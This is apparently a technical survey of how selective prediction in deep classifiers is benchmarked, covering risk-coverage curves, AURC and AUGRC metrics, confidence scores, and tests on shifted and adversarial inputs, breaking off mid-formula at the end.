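# Benchmarking selective prediction in deep networks on in-distribution, shifted and adversarial inputs

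## What selective prediction is and what a benchmark of it tests

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system either gives its model's prediction for an input or abstains. It should abstain when the prediction is likely to be wrong. When the model is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, this is usually called selective classification. Cattelan and Silva note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) that "reject option", "misclassification detection" and "failure prediction" are names for essentially the same problem.

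The idea is much older than deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) used statistical decision theory to look for the rule that would read badly printed characters with the lowest error rate at a given rate of rejection. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar motive today, with the example of a bank that scores loan applications by machine. A wrong score costs the bank money or denies an applicant a loan, but a banker in doubt would ask for more documents first. A classifier that falls short of its accuracy target may still be good enough on the inputs where its predictions are most trustworthy, and a specialist or the older system can handle the rest.

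A system that abstains on every input makes no errors but is useless, so any comparison of abstention methods has to measure both how often the system answers and how often it errs.

### The classifier, the selection rule and the curve

A selective classifier is a pair: a classifier $h$, which maps an input $x$ to a class $h(x)$, and a selection rule, which decides whether to release that prediction. Pugnana and colleagues allow the rule to be any function from inputs to "answer" or "abstain". In practice it nearly always consists of a confidence score $s(x)$, a number that ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy, and a threshold $t$:

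$$
\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge t \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Take a test set of $N$ labelled examples, and let $\ell_i$ equal 1 if the prediction on example $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right (the 0/1 loss). Coverage is the share of examples on which the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$
\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) \ge t], \qquad
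\text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} \ell_i \, \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) \ge t]}{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) \ge t]}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Some papers write $>$ instead of $\ge$, which matters only when a score equals the threshold.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and, when they are ranked by confidence score, the 4th, 8th and 10th are wrong. Each row of the table gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold is set at that row's score.

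| Place | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | correct | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | correct | 60% | 1/6 ≈ 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | correct | 70% | 1/7 ≈ 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.62 | correct | 90% | 2/9 ≈ 22.2% |
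| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. Here the risk is zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25% with the first error, falls to 14.3% after three more correct answers, and jumps again at the eighth prediction. Abstaining more can therefore make the remaining answers less safe. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.93 cuts coverage from 70% to 40% and raises the selective risk from 14.3% to 25%.

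How a user reads the curve depends on whether they fix a maximum risk or a minimum coverage in advance. Someone who can tolerate a selective risk of at most 15% would set the threshold at 0.80 and answer seven of the ten inputs. Someone who must answer at least 80% of inputs has to accept a risk of 22.2%, and would answer nine inputs because answering only eight gives a higher risk. A perfect ranking of the same predictions would put the three errors last, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise through 12.5% and 22.2% to 30%. Both curves end at 30% because selective risk at full coverage is the classifier's ordinary error rate, which no confidence score can change.

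A benchmark of selective prediction repeats this computation over many test sets, scores and networks, and usually summarises each curve with a single number, such as the area under it (AURC, where lower is better). It uses the correct labels only at this stage, to mark predictions right or wrong. The curve can fall because the classifier makes fewer errors or because the score places its errors further down the order. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call these preventing failures and detecting them. To compare scores, they therefore hold the network's architecture and training procedure fixed as far as possible. A study that compares architectures keeps the score fixed instead, and the top architecture may rank first only because it is more accurate.

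### Chow's rule and the assumption behind it

The oldest candidate for a confidence score comes with a proof of optimality, though a conditional one. A neural classifier computes one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$
\sigma_k(z) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}
$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest softmax value. When used as a confidence score, this value is called the softmax response, though many papers call it MaxProb, MSP or MSR.

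Suppose the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, so that $\sigma_k(z) = P(y = k \mid x)$ for every class and input. A prediction with softmax response $p$ would then be wrong with probability $1 - p$. If the system must leave a fixed number of inputs unanswered, the expected number of errors is the sum of $1 - p$ over the inputs it answers. Rejecting the inputs with the lowest $p$ first minimizes this sum, so this strategy, known as Chow's rule, is optimal for the 0/1 loss.

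The classical version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a penalty of $c$, below one half, to an abstention. The system should answer when its probability of error, $1 - p$, is less than $c$. With two classes and $c = 0.2$, it predicts "positive" when the probability of the positive class exceeds 0.8, "negative" when that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact probability. Values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same prediction, so it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares this formulation with two others that need no penalty for abstention. One fixes the selective risk and maximises coverage, while the other fixes coverage and minimises the risk.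 These correspond to the two users in the ten-prediction example, and with true probabilities the same ranking would serve both.

Deep networks fail to meet this condition. Their softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but they need not equal the true class probabilities at each input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) singles out deep networks as a case where those probabilities are especially hard to estimate. Once the estimates contain errors, the guarantee no longer holds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already made this point and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a remedy.

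Estimation errors do harm, however, when they vary from input to input, because they can then change the order of the predictions. If a network overstated all its probabilities by the same increasing function, the order would stay the same and so would the curve. But suppose one prediction has a true chance of 0.9 of being right and a softmax response of 0.85, while another has a true chance of 0.6 and a response of 0.95. The system will accept the worse prediction first. Cattelan and Silva show this kind of problem in EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier. When the softmax response ranks its predictions, its selective risk never falls below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage the risk rises as the threshold becomes stricter. By contrast, ViT-L/16-384 reaches 2% risk while answering 61.9% of inputs.

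Chow's rule thus makes the softmax response the natural baseline, and leaves it open whether another score does better on a given network.

### Ranking, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Selective prediction needs a score that ranks wrong predictions below correct ones. Two similar-sounding tasks often use the same methods, but a score can do well on either and still fail at this ranking.

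Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Among predictions with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. If all ten predictions in the table had a score of 0.7, calibration would be perfect because seven of the ten are right, but no threshold could separate them, so the system would have to answer everything or nothing. Halving the table's original scores would lower the average stated confidence to about 41% while accuracy remained at 70%. Calibration would then be poor, but the risk–coverage curve would not change. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a system which only compares scores with a cut-off does not need calibrated scores, because its operator can choose the cut-off on a validation set. Calibration matters when a person reads the score itself, as a doctor might. Cattelan and Silva cite several studies in which optimising for calibration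 can harm selective classification.

Out-of-distribution detection separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how this differs from failure detection with a hypothetical classifier trained to tell apes from bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed absent from the training photographs, a perfect out-of-distribution detector still flags the picture as unfamiliar, and the system discards a correct answer. If the classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of a bear as an ape, the same detector passes the picture as familiar, and the system accepts the error. For text, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, reject abstaining on every unfamiliar input as too conservative, since models answer a significant fraction of such inputs correctly.

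Jaeger and colleagues found the same gap with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained to read house-number digits. They compared the softmax response with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training classes. On ordinary test images the softmax response had the better AURC, 4.02 against 5.21 on a scale multiplied by 1,000. When the test included digits withheld from training, the Mahalanobis distance did better, 124 against 147. They chose training settings separately for the two scores, so some of each difference may come from the classifier. The reversal still fits a broader finding about feature-based detectors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that methods built to flag unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse than the softmax response at catching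 a classifier's own mistakes.

### Three kinds of test input

How well a method appears to perform therefore depends on which inputs the benchmark uses. In-distribution test examples come from the same source as the training examples. For the ape-and-bear classifier, one such example is a bear photograph that comes from the same collection as the training pictures but was not used in training. The classifier still makes errors on such inputs, for instance because a tree hides most of the animal or because the network fitted the training data badly.

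In the shifted setting, test inputs come from a different source than the training data. Under covariate shift, they still belong to classes the network has learned. A blurred photograph of a bear still shows a bear, an ape of an unseen breed is still an ape, and a tissue scan from a hospital that contributed no training data still either contains a tumour or does not. The classifier can get any of these right, so the system should answer some and abstain on others. Under new-class shift, the input belongs to no class the network has learned. Jaeger and colleagues use a meerkat, which is another animal, and a house number, which is unrelated to the learned classes. The classifier is wrong whether it chooses "ape" or "bear", so the system should always abstain. A test set of only new-class inputs would give a selective risk of 100% at every coverage above zero, whatever the confidence score,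 so a benchmark has to mix them with familiar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues also remove the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, to measure only how well a score separates new-class inputs from correctly classified ones.

Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" for either kind of shift. Varshney and colleagues train a text classifier on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and then test it on DNLI, whose pairs come from dialogue. They call this out-of-domain testing. The three labels remain valid, so this is covariate shift, and the results do not directly apply to inputs that fit none of a model's labels, such as meerkats.

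Adversarial inputs are designed to be hard for the model. One kind is made with an adversarial perturbation, a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, computed to make the model err or to corrupt its confidence score. The attacker usually limits the size of every entry of $\delta$ to a small bound $\varepsilon$ and uses the network's gradients to look for the most harmful change within that bound. A photograph of a bear, altered by a few brightness levels per pixel, may look the same to a person, yet the network may classify it as "ape" with a softmax response of 0.99. Against a selective classifier, the attacker can also leave the correct prediction "bear" in place and push its score below the threshold, so that the system abstains unnecessarily.

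An adversarial test set is a fixed collection of examples that people have written or selected to exploit a known weakness. Varshney and colleagues use HANS, which targets classifiers that infer entailment from shared words, and PAWS, which scrambles word order to produce sentences that look like paraphrases but are not. One such pair would be "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which use the same words but differ in meaning. These examples are not computed against the particular network under test, so a good result on them is not evidence that the network can resist an attacker who does compute them that way. The distinction between adversarial test sets and ordinary shift is also not always clear. Shin and Kim call ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, "natural-adversarial", and count it among the natural distribution shifts.

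## Choosing the metric

The choice of metric for summarising each risk–coverage curve as a single number can change which method a benchmark ranks first. Researchers disagree mainly about whether the metric should reflect the classifier's accuracy as well as how well its confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors, and about how heavily high-confidence errors should count.

### The area under the curve and its two reference values

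The most common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). On a test set of $N$ examples, it is the mean of the selective risks that result from answering only the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on up to all $N$:

$$
\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_{(i)}
$$

Here $\ell_{(i)}$ is the 0/1 loss of the prediction in place $i$. In the ten-prediction example, the selective risks add up to about 1.532, so the AURC is 0.153.

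The same total can be split by error. An error in place $k$ enters the answers once the system answers $k$ inputs, and from then on it adds $1/t$ to the risk whenever the system answers $t$ inputs. Its whole contribution is

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=k}^{N}\frac{1}{t}.
$$

The most confident error, in 4th place, therefore adds 0.110 to the AURC, which is 72% of the total. The errors in 8th and 10th place add 0.034 and 0.010. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of this weighting as the test set grows. In that limit, AURC is the error rate with each error multiplied by $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of predictions that rank at least as high as the error. The multiplier is 4.6 for an error at the top 1% mark, 0.69 at the midpoint and 0.11 at the 90% mark.

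Two reference values help in reading an AURC. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate. If the score ranks predictions at random, the expected selective risk is $e$ at every coverage, and so the expected AURC is $e$. If the ranking is perfect, the risk stays at zero until coverage $c$ reaches $1-e$. Beyond that point, errors make up $c-(1-e)$ of the answered share $c$, which gives

$$
\text{AURC}^{*} = \int_{1-e}^{1} \frac{c-(1-e)}{c}\,dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).
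$$

With $e = 0.3$, the perfect value is 0.050, but for the ten predictions it is 0.065 because a curve with ten points is coarse.

The AURCs of a perfect score and a random score both depend on the classifier's error rate $e$, so an AURC means little to a reader who does not know $e$. Cattelan and Silva point out that an AURC of 0.05 can belong to a perfect score on one classifier and to a random score on another. By the formulas, the first classifier has an error rate of about 30% and the second has an error rate of 5%.

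Under shift this becomes a serious problem, because the error rate usually rises. Cattelan and Silva report that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has an accuracy of 80.84% on ImageNet photographs and 26.51% on their most heavily corrupted versions. At those error rates, the AURC of a perfect ranking rises from 0.020 to 0.383. A random score on the clean photographs has an expected AURC of 0.19, so it would look twice as good as a perfect score on the corrupted ones. A higher AURC on a shifted test set than on an ordinary one is therefore no evidence that the score has become worse at ranking. Comparing two scores on the same shifted inputs and the same classifier is still fair, because both have the same reference values.

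### Taking the error rate out

Excess AURC is the AURC of a score minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. For the ten predictions it is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. A perfect ranking gives zero at any accuracy, but the value for a useless ranking varies with accuracy. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of two classifiers that each assign the same score to all their predictions. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.318 and the one with 80% accuracy has a lower, and therefore better, value of 0.178, even though neither ranks its predictions.

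Cattelan and Silva correct for this by dividing by the excess AURC of a random score:

$$
\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}}{e - \text{AURC}^{*}}
$$

For every classifier, a perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ten predictions score 0.088/0.235 ≈ 0.38, so their ranking is 38% of the way from perfect to random. Cattelan and Silva want this measure to rise and fall with AURC because they tune confidence scores on held-out data. On a fixed classifier, the setting with the lowest normalised AURC also has the lowest AURC. If they tuned for a different ranking metric, they might choose a score with a worse risk–coverage curve.

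Failure AUROC is the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, and it is not computed from the risk-coverage curve. Seven of the ten predictions are correct and three are wrong, which gives 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Three correct predictions rank above the error in 4th place, six above the error in 8th place and seven above the error in 10th place, so 16 pairs are in the right order and the failure AUROC is 16/21 ≈ 0.76. At any error rate, a random confidence score has an expected failure AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has a failure AUROC of 1.

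Failure AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, so it can improve when a classifier makes more errors. Ding and colleagues raise this objection by comparing two classifiers with the same confidence scores, one of which gets wrong the least confident predictions that the other gets right. In the ten-prediction example, if the prediction in 9th place becomes an error, accuracy drops from 70% to 60% and selective risk is no lower at any coverage. Failure AUROC still rises from 0.76 to 0.88, because 21 of the 24 pairs are now in the right order. AURC gets worse, from 0.153 to 0.174. Galil and colleagues answer the objection at length.

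Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's scores would be unlikely to stay fixed if its predictions changed. In their survey of 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between failure AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't dominate comparisons of existing networks. They also argue that a classifier altered in this way until its failure AUROC reached 1 would be an improvement, because its users would know exactly when to trust it. That argument is weaker, because turning the 5th, 6th, 7th and 9th predictions into errors produces a perfect failure AUROC with zero risk up to 30% coverage, which the original classifier already offered.

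### Two models for the stock market

Galil and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the metrics can differ. Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and has a confidence of 0.95 in every prediction. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

They also measure coverage at a required accuracy, which they call the selective accuracy constraint. This is the largest share of inputs that the system can answer while keeping its answers as accurate as the user requires. The required accuracy in the table is 96%.

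| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| Normalised AURC | 1 | 0 | B |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage at 96% accuracy | 0% | 40% | B |

Model A's AURC equals its error rate, since its constant score amounts to a random ranking. Model B ranks perfectly, so its AURC is 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.23. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12, which doesn't change the order of the two models.) Model A also does better on expected calibration error, a standard measure of calibration, with 0 against Model B's 0.4.

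Galil and colleagues regard Model B as the obvious choice, because an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never loses. This is true for an investor who can't afford any losses. Out of 100 shares, Model A makes 95 right calls and 5 wrong ones, while Model B's 0.6 predictions give 40 right calls and no wrong ones. If a right call earns one unit, Model A earns more unless a wrong call loses more than 11 units. Model B has the lower selective risk up to a coverage of about 42%, and Model A has the lower risk above that.

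AURC suits someone choosing a complete system before its coverage is fixed, since it weights every coverage equally. Failure AUROC suits a researcher who designs confidence scores and wants to know whether the ranking has improved, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Normalised AURC suits the same researcher when the eventual aim is a low AURC. Coverage at a fixed accuracy suits an operator with a contractual or clinical accuracy target, but it can change sharply when the target changes slightly. For example, Model A answers every input if the target is 95% and none if it is 95.1%.

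### Methods that change the classifier

Many abstention methods change the network's predictions, which makes the metric harder to choose. Some add a term to the training loss. Others, such as Monte Carlo dropout, switch off random units of the network at test time and average several passes, which can change the predicted class. Each of these methods therefore has its own set of errors to detect, which is the main reason Jaeger and colleagues give for using AURC.

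They illustrate this with their ape-and-bear classifier and three hypothetical methods that output identical confidence scores. Training with method 1 lowers the classifier's accuracy. Method 2 changes which pictures the classifier gets wrong, but not how many, and method 3 changes nothing. The failure AUROCs differ widely, and method 1 has the best one even though it added errors. Its score rises for the same reason as that of the classifier whose 9th prediction turned into an error. Jaeger and colleagues describe a similar weakness in average precision, another ranking metric, when errors count as the class to be found. Average precision is then typically highest at the start of training, when the network makes many mistakes.

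If a benchmark reports accuracy and failure AUROC separately, readers have to decide how to weigh one against the other. AURC sets this weighting by averaging the error rate among answered inputs over all thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues consider the weighting natural because it follows from the system's purpose, which is to avoid undetected errors.

### The objection to AURC and the generalised curve

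In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept that one number should combine accuracy and ranking, but argue that AURC combines them badly. Jaeger is a co-author, so the paper revises his own earlier recommendation.

Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it. A patient whose diagnosis has passed the threshold needs this figure. When a benchmark averages over thresholds, it is not yet settled which predictions are accepted, so Traub and colleagues think the benchmark should measure the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. This generalised risk is the number of accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and lower is better.

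A short argument with two random draws gives its value. Draw predictions $a$ and $b$ from the test data and use the score of $a$ as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that $b$ is wrong and scores above $a$. With probability $e^2$ both are wrong, and $b$ then outranks $a$ half the time. With probability $e(1-e)$, $a$ is right and $b$ is wrong, and $b$ then outranks $a$ with probability 1 − failure AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

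$$
\text{AUGRC} = e\left(\frac{e}{2} + (1-e)(1-\text{failure AUROC})\right).
$$

For the ten predictions, AUGRC is 0.3 × (0.15 + 0.7 × 5/21) = 0.095. A perfect ranking gives $e^2/2$ and a random one $e/2$. AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or failure AUROC rises with the other held fixed. The classifier that gets its 9th prediction wrong is worse than the original, and its AUGRC is correctly higher, at 0.11.

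The practical difference from AURC lies in the weight of confident errors. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds almost 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. It adds only twice as much to the AUGRC, because there the contribution of an error in place $k$ falls in a straight line, as $(N-k+1)/N^2$. (The appendix of Traub and colleagues prints $N-k-1$, apparently by a slip.)

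Traub and colleagues show the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by comparing DeepGamblers, which trains the network with an extra output for abstaining, with an entropy score computed by Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers has the higher accuracy and failure AUROC, yet its AURC is worse because four of its 446 mistakes fall within the most confident 27% of predictions and produce tall peaks in the selective risk. Among the most confident mistakes of both methods, they found ambiguous or mislabelled images. A few faulty labels can therefore decide a comparison by AURC, which is a stronger reason to distrust the metric than any formal requirement.

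One of those formal requirements is that a metric must improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays fixed. AURC violates this requirement, but only when ranking quality is measured by failure AUROC. Failure AUROC would be a poor measure for someone who plans to answer only the most trustworthy third of the inputs, because they have good reason to care more about an error at the top of the ranking than one in the middle.

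The choice of metric can change which methods rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets from the FD-Shifts benchmark, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The top three methods changed on five of the six datasets. In the ranks they reported for the original test sets, the methods in the top three changed on only three datasets. In the main comparison, they also chose training settings separately for each metric. With the same settings for both metrics, the top three changed on only two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number digits of SVHN.

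The settings can affect how much a method's rank changes between metrics. On BREEDS, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, the entropy score of a DeepGamblers network ranks seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC, but with common settings it moves only from first to second. On CIFAR-10, however, the DeepGamblers abstention score moves from eighth to third with or without common settings. Ranks can also make small gaps look large. On SVHN, the softmax response ranks sixth by AUGRC with a value of 3.44, while the best method has 3.38 (both multiplied by 1,000).

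For many comparisons, AUGRC adds nothing to failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that two scores computed from one predictor share the same error rate $e$, and with $e$ fixed, the formula makes AUGRC a linear function of failure AUROC, so the two metrics rank the scores identically. AUGRC is useful when methods change the classifier, the case that led Jaeger and colleagues to AURC. It also extends to graded losses, such as the overlap measures used for organ segmentation in scans, whereas failure AUROC requires every prediction to be either right or wrong.

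### Crossing curves and the low-coverage end

No single area-under-the-curve metric can help a user choose between two curves that cross. For example, a classifier might get seven of ten inputs right, and two confidence scores might rank its three errors differently.

| Places of the errors | Risk at 30% coverage | at 50% | at 60% | at 80% | at 90% | AURC | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
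| 3, 9, 10 | 33.3% | 20% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 0.174 | 0.76 | 0.095 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 25% | 33.3% | 0.134 | 0.76 | 0.095 |

The two scores have the same failure AUROC and AUGRC, but the one with errors in places 6, 7 and 9 has a clearly better AURC. That score is a good choice for someone who answers half the inputs, but not for someone who must answer 80%.

Galil and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the image classifier whose selective risk never drops below 5%, has better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, and Cattelan and Silva report that it reaches 98% at a coverage of 36.2%. EfficientNet-V2-XL's weakness where its scores are highest is obscured in the AURC because the networks differ in accuracy and a large share of the AURC comes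 from middling and high coverage. Such a weakness would be even less visible in AUGRC, because generalised risk is selective risk times coverage, so a 20% selective risk at 10% coverage counts as only 2%.

Recent applied work has also found that the area under the curve and the error rate at a single operating point can rank methods differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a Monte Carlo dropout experiment in which a policy that was best at coverages of 50 to 70% had a good area but a poor error rate at 80% coverage. In one test in *One Score, Two Decisions*, the gap between the two best candidates did better than the raw score over the whole curve, but the raw score was 8.2 percentage points ahead at the chosen operating point. Neither difference was statistically resolved, so neither supports a strong conclusion.

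A user who knows which range of coverage matters can average the selective risk over that range alone, as Galil and colleagues suggest. Traub and colleagues mention a partial AUGRC for the same purpose. Another option is to report both an area and an operating point. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports AURC together with the coverage achieved at a target risk. The operating point must be measured on enough examples. At 5% coverage of a 1,000-example test set, the model answers only 50 examples, so a single error is enough to miss a 99% accuracy target.

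### Estimating the area from a finite test set

AURC is also hard to estimate, mainly because the selective risks at the lowest coverages are averages over very few predictions. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) recommends AURC but warns that the curve may be incomplete as coverage approaches zero. If the most confident prediction in a test set of 100 examples is wrong, that error adds 0.052 to the AURC, about as much as the entire AURC of a perfect ranking at a 30% error rate, but adds 0.01 to the AUGRC.

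Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimate of AURC is generally biased but converges to the true value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$ for $n$ examples. They also split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared each batch's estimate with the value on the full set. The error shrank steadily as the batches grew. The error of SELE, a simpler stand-in for AURC that Franc and colleagues had proposed, did not always shrink. SELE was well below the true AURC, and doubling it usually overshot. A benchmark does not need the approximation, since most of the computation for AURC itself is sorting the scores.

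Because AURC can be viewed as a reweighted error rate, it has also been used as a training objective. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned networks on it, replacing the count of errors with a smooth loss. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached an AURC of 0.045, compared with 0.050 after fine-tuning with the standard loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) relates this weighting to the inverse focal loss, an existing training loss that also emphasises confident examples. A network trained on AURC has an advantage in a benchmark that ranks by AURC, so a second metric is advisable.

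Two programs can report different values for the same predictions, and one reason is that they order tied scores differently. All of Model A's predictions share one score, so a program that leaves them in file order could report anything from 0.001 to 0.20, depending on where the errors are in the file. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, therefore uses the expected risk over random orderings of tied predictions, which gives Model A the correct value of 0.05.

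The rule for computing the area also affects the result. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the generalised curve with straight lines. A plain average over the $N$ points is higher by $e/(2N)$, so for the ten predictions it gives 0.11 instead of 0.095. The increase is the same for two scores on one classifier, so they keep their order, but classifiers with different error rates can change rank on a small test set.

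With cross-validation, which trains and tests on several splits of the data, AURC can be computed for each split or on the pooled predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports it separately for each of five splits, which gives a mean and a standard deviation and shows whether a difference between methods is consistent. Because the study also rescales the confidence scores differently in each split, pooling the predictions mixes scores that are on different scales, and the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the mean of the five.

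## The abstention methods and how each one works

A confidence score can come from the outputs of a single network, several predictions for the same input, an extra output trained for abstaining, a second model that predicts errors, or the input's distance to the training data. Some of these methods require retraining the network, which someone who has downloaded a finished network usually can't do. Tuning or learning a score also requires spare labelled data.

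### Scores from the outputs of one network

The simplest scores are functions of the logits. Suppose a network with four classes produces the logits (3, 2.5, −10, −10) for input A and (3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) for input B. On A, two classes have similar logits and the other two are practically ruled out. On B, one class has the highest logit and the other three are tied. The table applies six scores described by Cattelan and Silva to both inputs. The predicted class is $\hat y$, and for every score a higher value means a more trustworthy prediction.

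| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | $\sigma_{\hat y}$ | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Softmax margin | $\sigma_{\hat y} - \max_{k\neq\hat y}\sigma_k$ | 0.245 | 0.465 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k \sigma_k \ln \sigma_k$ | −0.663 | −1.114 |
| Negative Gini index | $-1 + \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ | −0.470 | −0.588 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{\hat y}$ | 3 | 3 |
| Logit margin | $z_{\hat y} - \max_{k\neq\hat y} z_k$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |

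Three scores rank A first, two rank B first, and the maximum logit gives a tie. The two margins are low when the top two classes score close together, so they should catch confusions between two similar classes. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes, as it is for an input that resembles no particular class. The softmax response depends only on the top class's probability. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, ranking B first would be a mistake by Chow's rule, so the other scores can improve on the softmax response only where those outputs are inaccurate.

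The maximum logit contains information that the softmax function removes. Adding 10 to all four logits of input A raises the maximum logit from 3 to 13 but leaves every softmax output unchanged. The standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax outputs, so training does not directly control the size of any constant added to all the logits. That constant may carry a useful signal about the input, or it may be noise.

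These scores need only one pass through the network, with no retraining or extra labels. Cattelan and Silva trace their first real application to Le Cun and colleagues, who used the logit margin in 1990. The more recent DOCTOR has two versions, but in this setting one is equivalent to the Gini index and the other to the softmax response, so neither produces a new ranking.

With two classes, the logit margin $m$ determines the softmax response, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, as well as the softmax margin, entropy and Gini index. All five scores produce the same ranking, so a benchmark on two-class tasks cannot distinguish them. The maximum logit can produce a different ranking. For example, it ranks logits of (3, 2.5) above (2, −2), although the second pair has a much larger margin.

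In a two-class task, the softmax response always rejects inputs with probabilities around 0.5. This can be a poor choice when one class is rare. In a screening test for an uncommon disease, most patients have a probability of illness near zero, and the few near 0.5 may include a large share of the ill patients. Pugnana and colleagues include two methods, PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS, that reject a different band. Both estimate a lower and an upper bound for the probability of the rare class and abstain between them. The bounds are meant to keep abstention from worsening the classifier's ability to rank members of the rare class above the others. PLUGINAUC estimates them on held-out data, while AUCROSS uses cross-validation.

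### How temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and a temperature above 1 makes them more even. Guo and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 to improve calibration, and they choose $T$ by maximising the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels of held-out examples. The predicted class stays the same at every temperature, but the ranking of inputs by softmax confidence can change, even though one value of $T$ applies to all inputs.

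With two classes it does. The softmax response becomes $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, which rises with the margin $m$ whatever the temperature, so the input with the larger margin always ranks first. With more classes, let $d_k$ be the gap between the winning logit and the logit of class $k$. Then

$$
\sigma_{\hat y}(z/T) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq\hat y} e^{-d_k/T}},
$$

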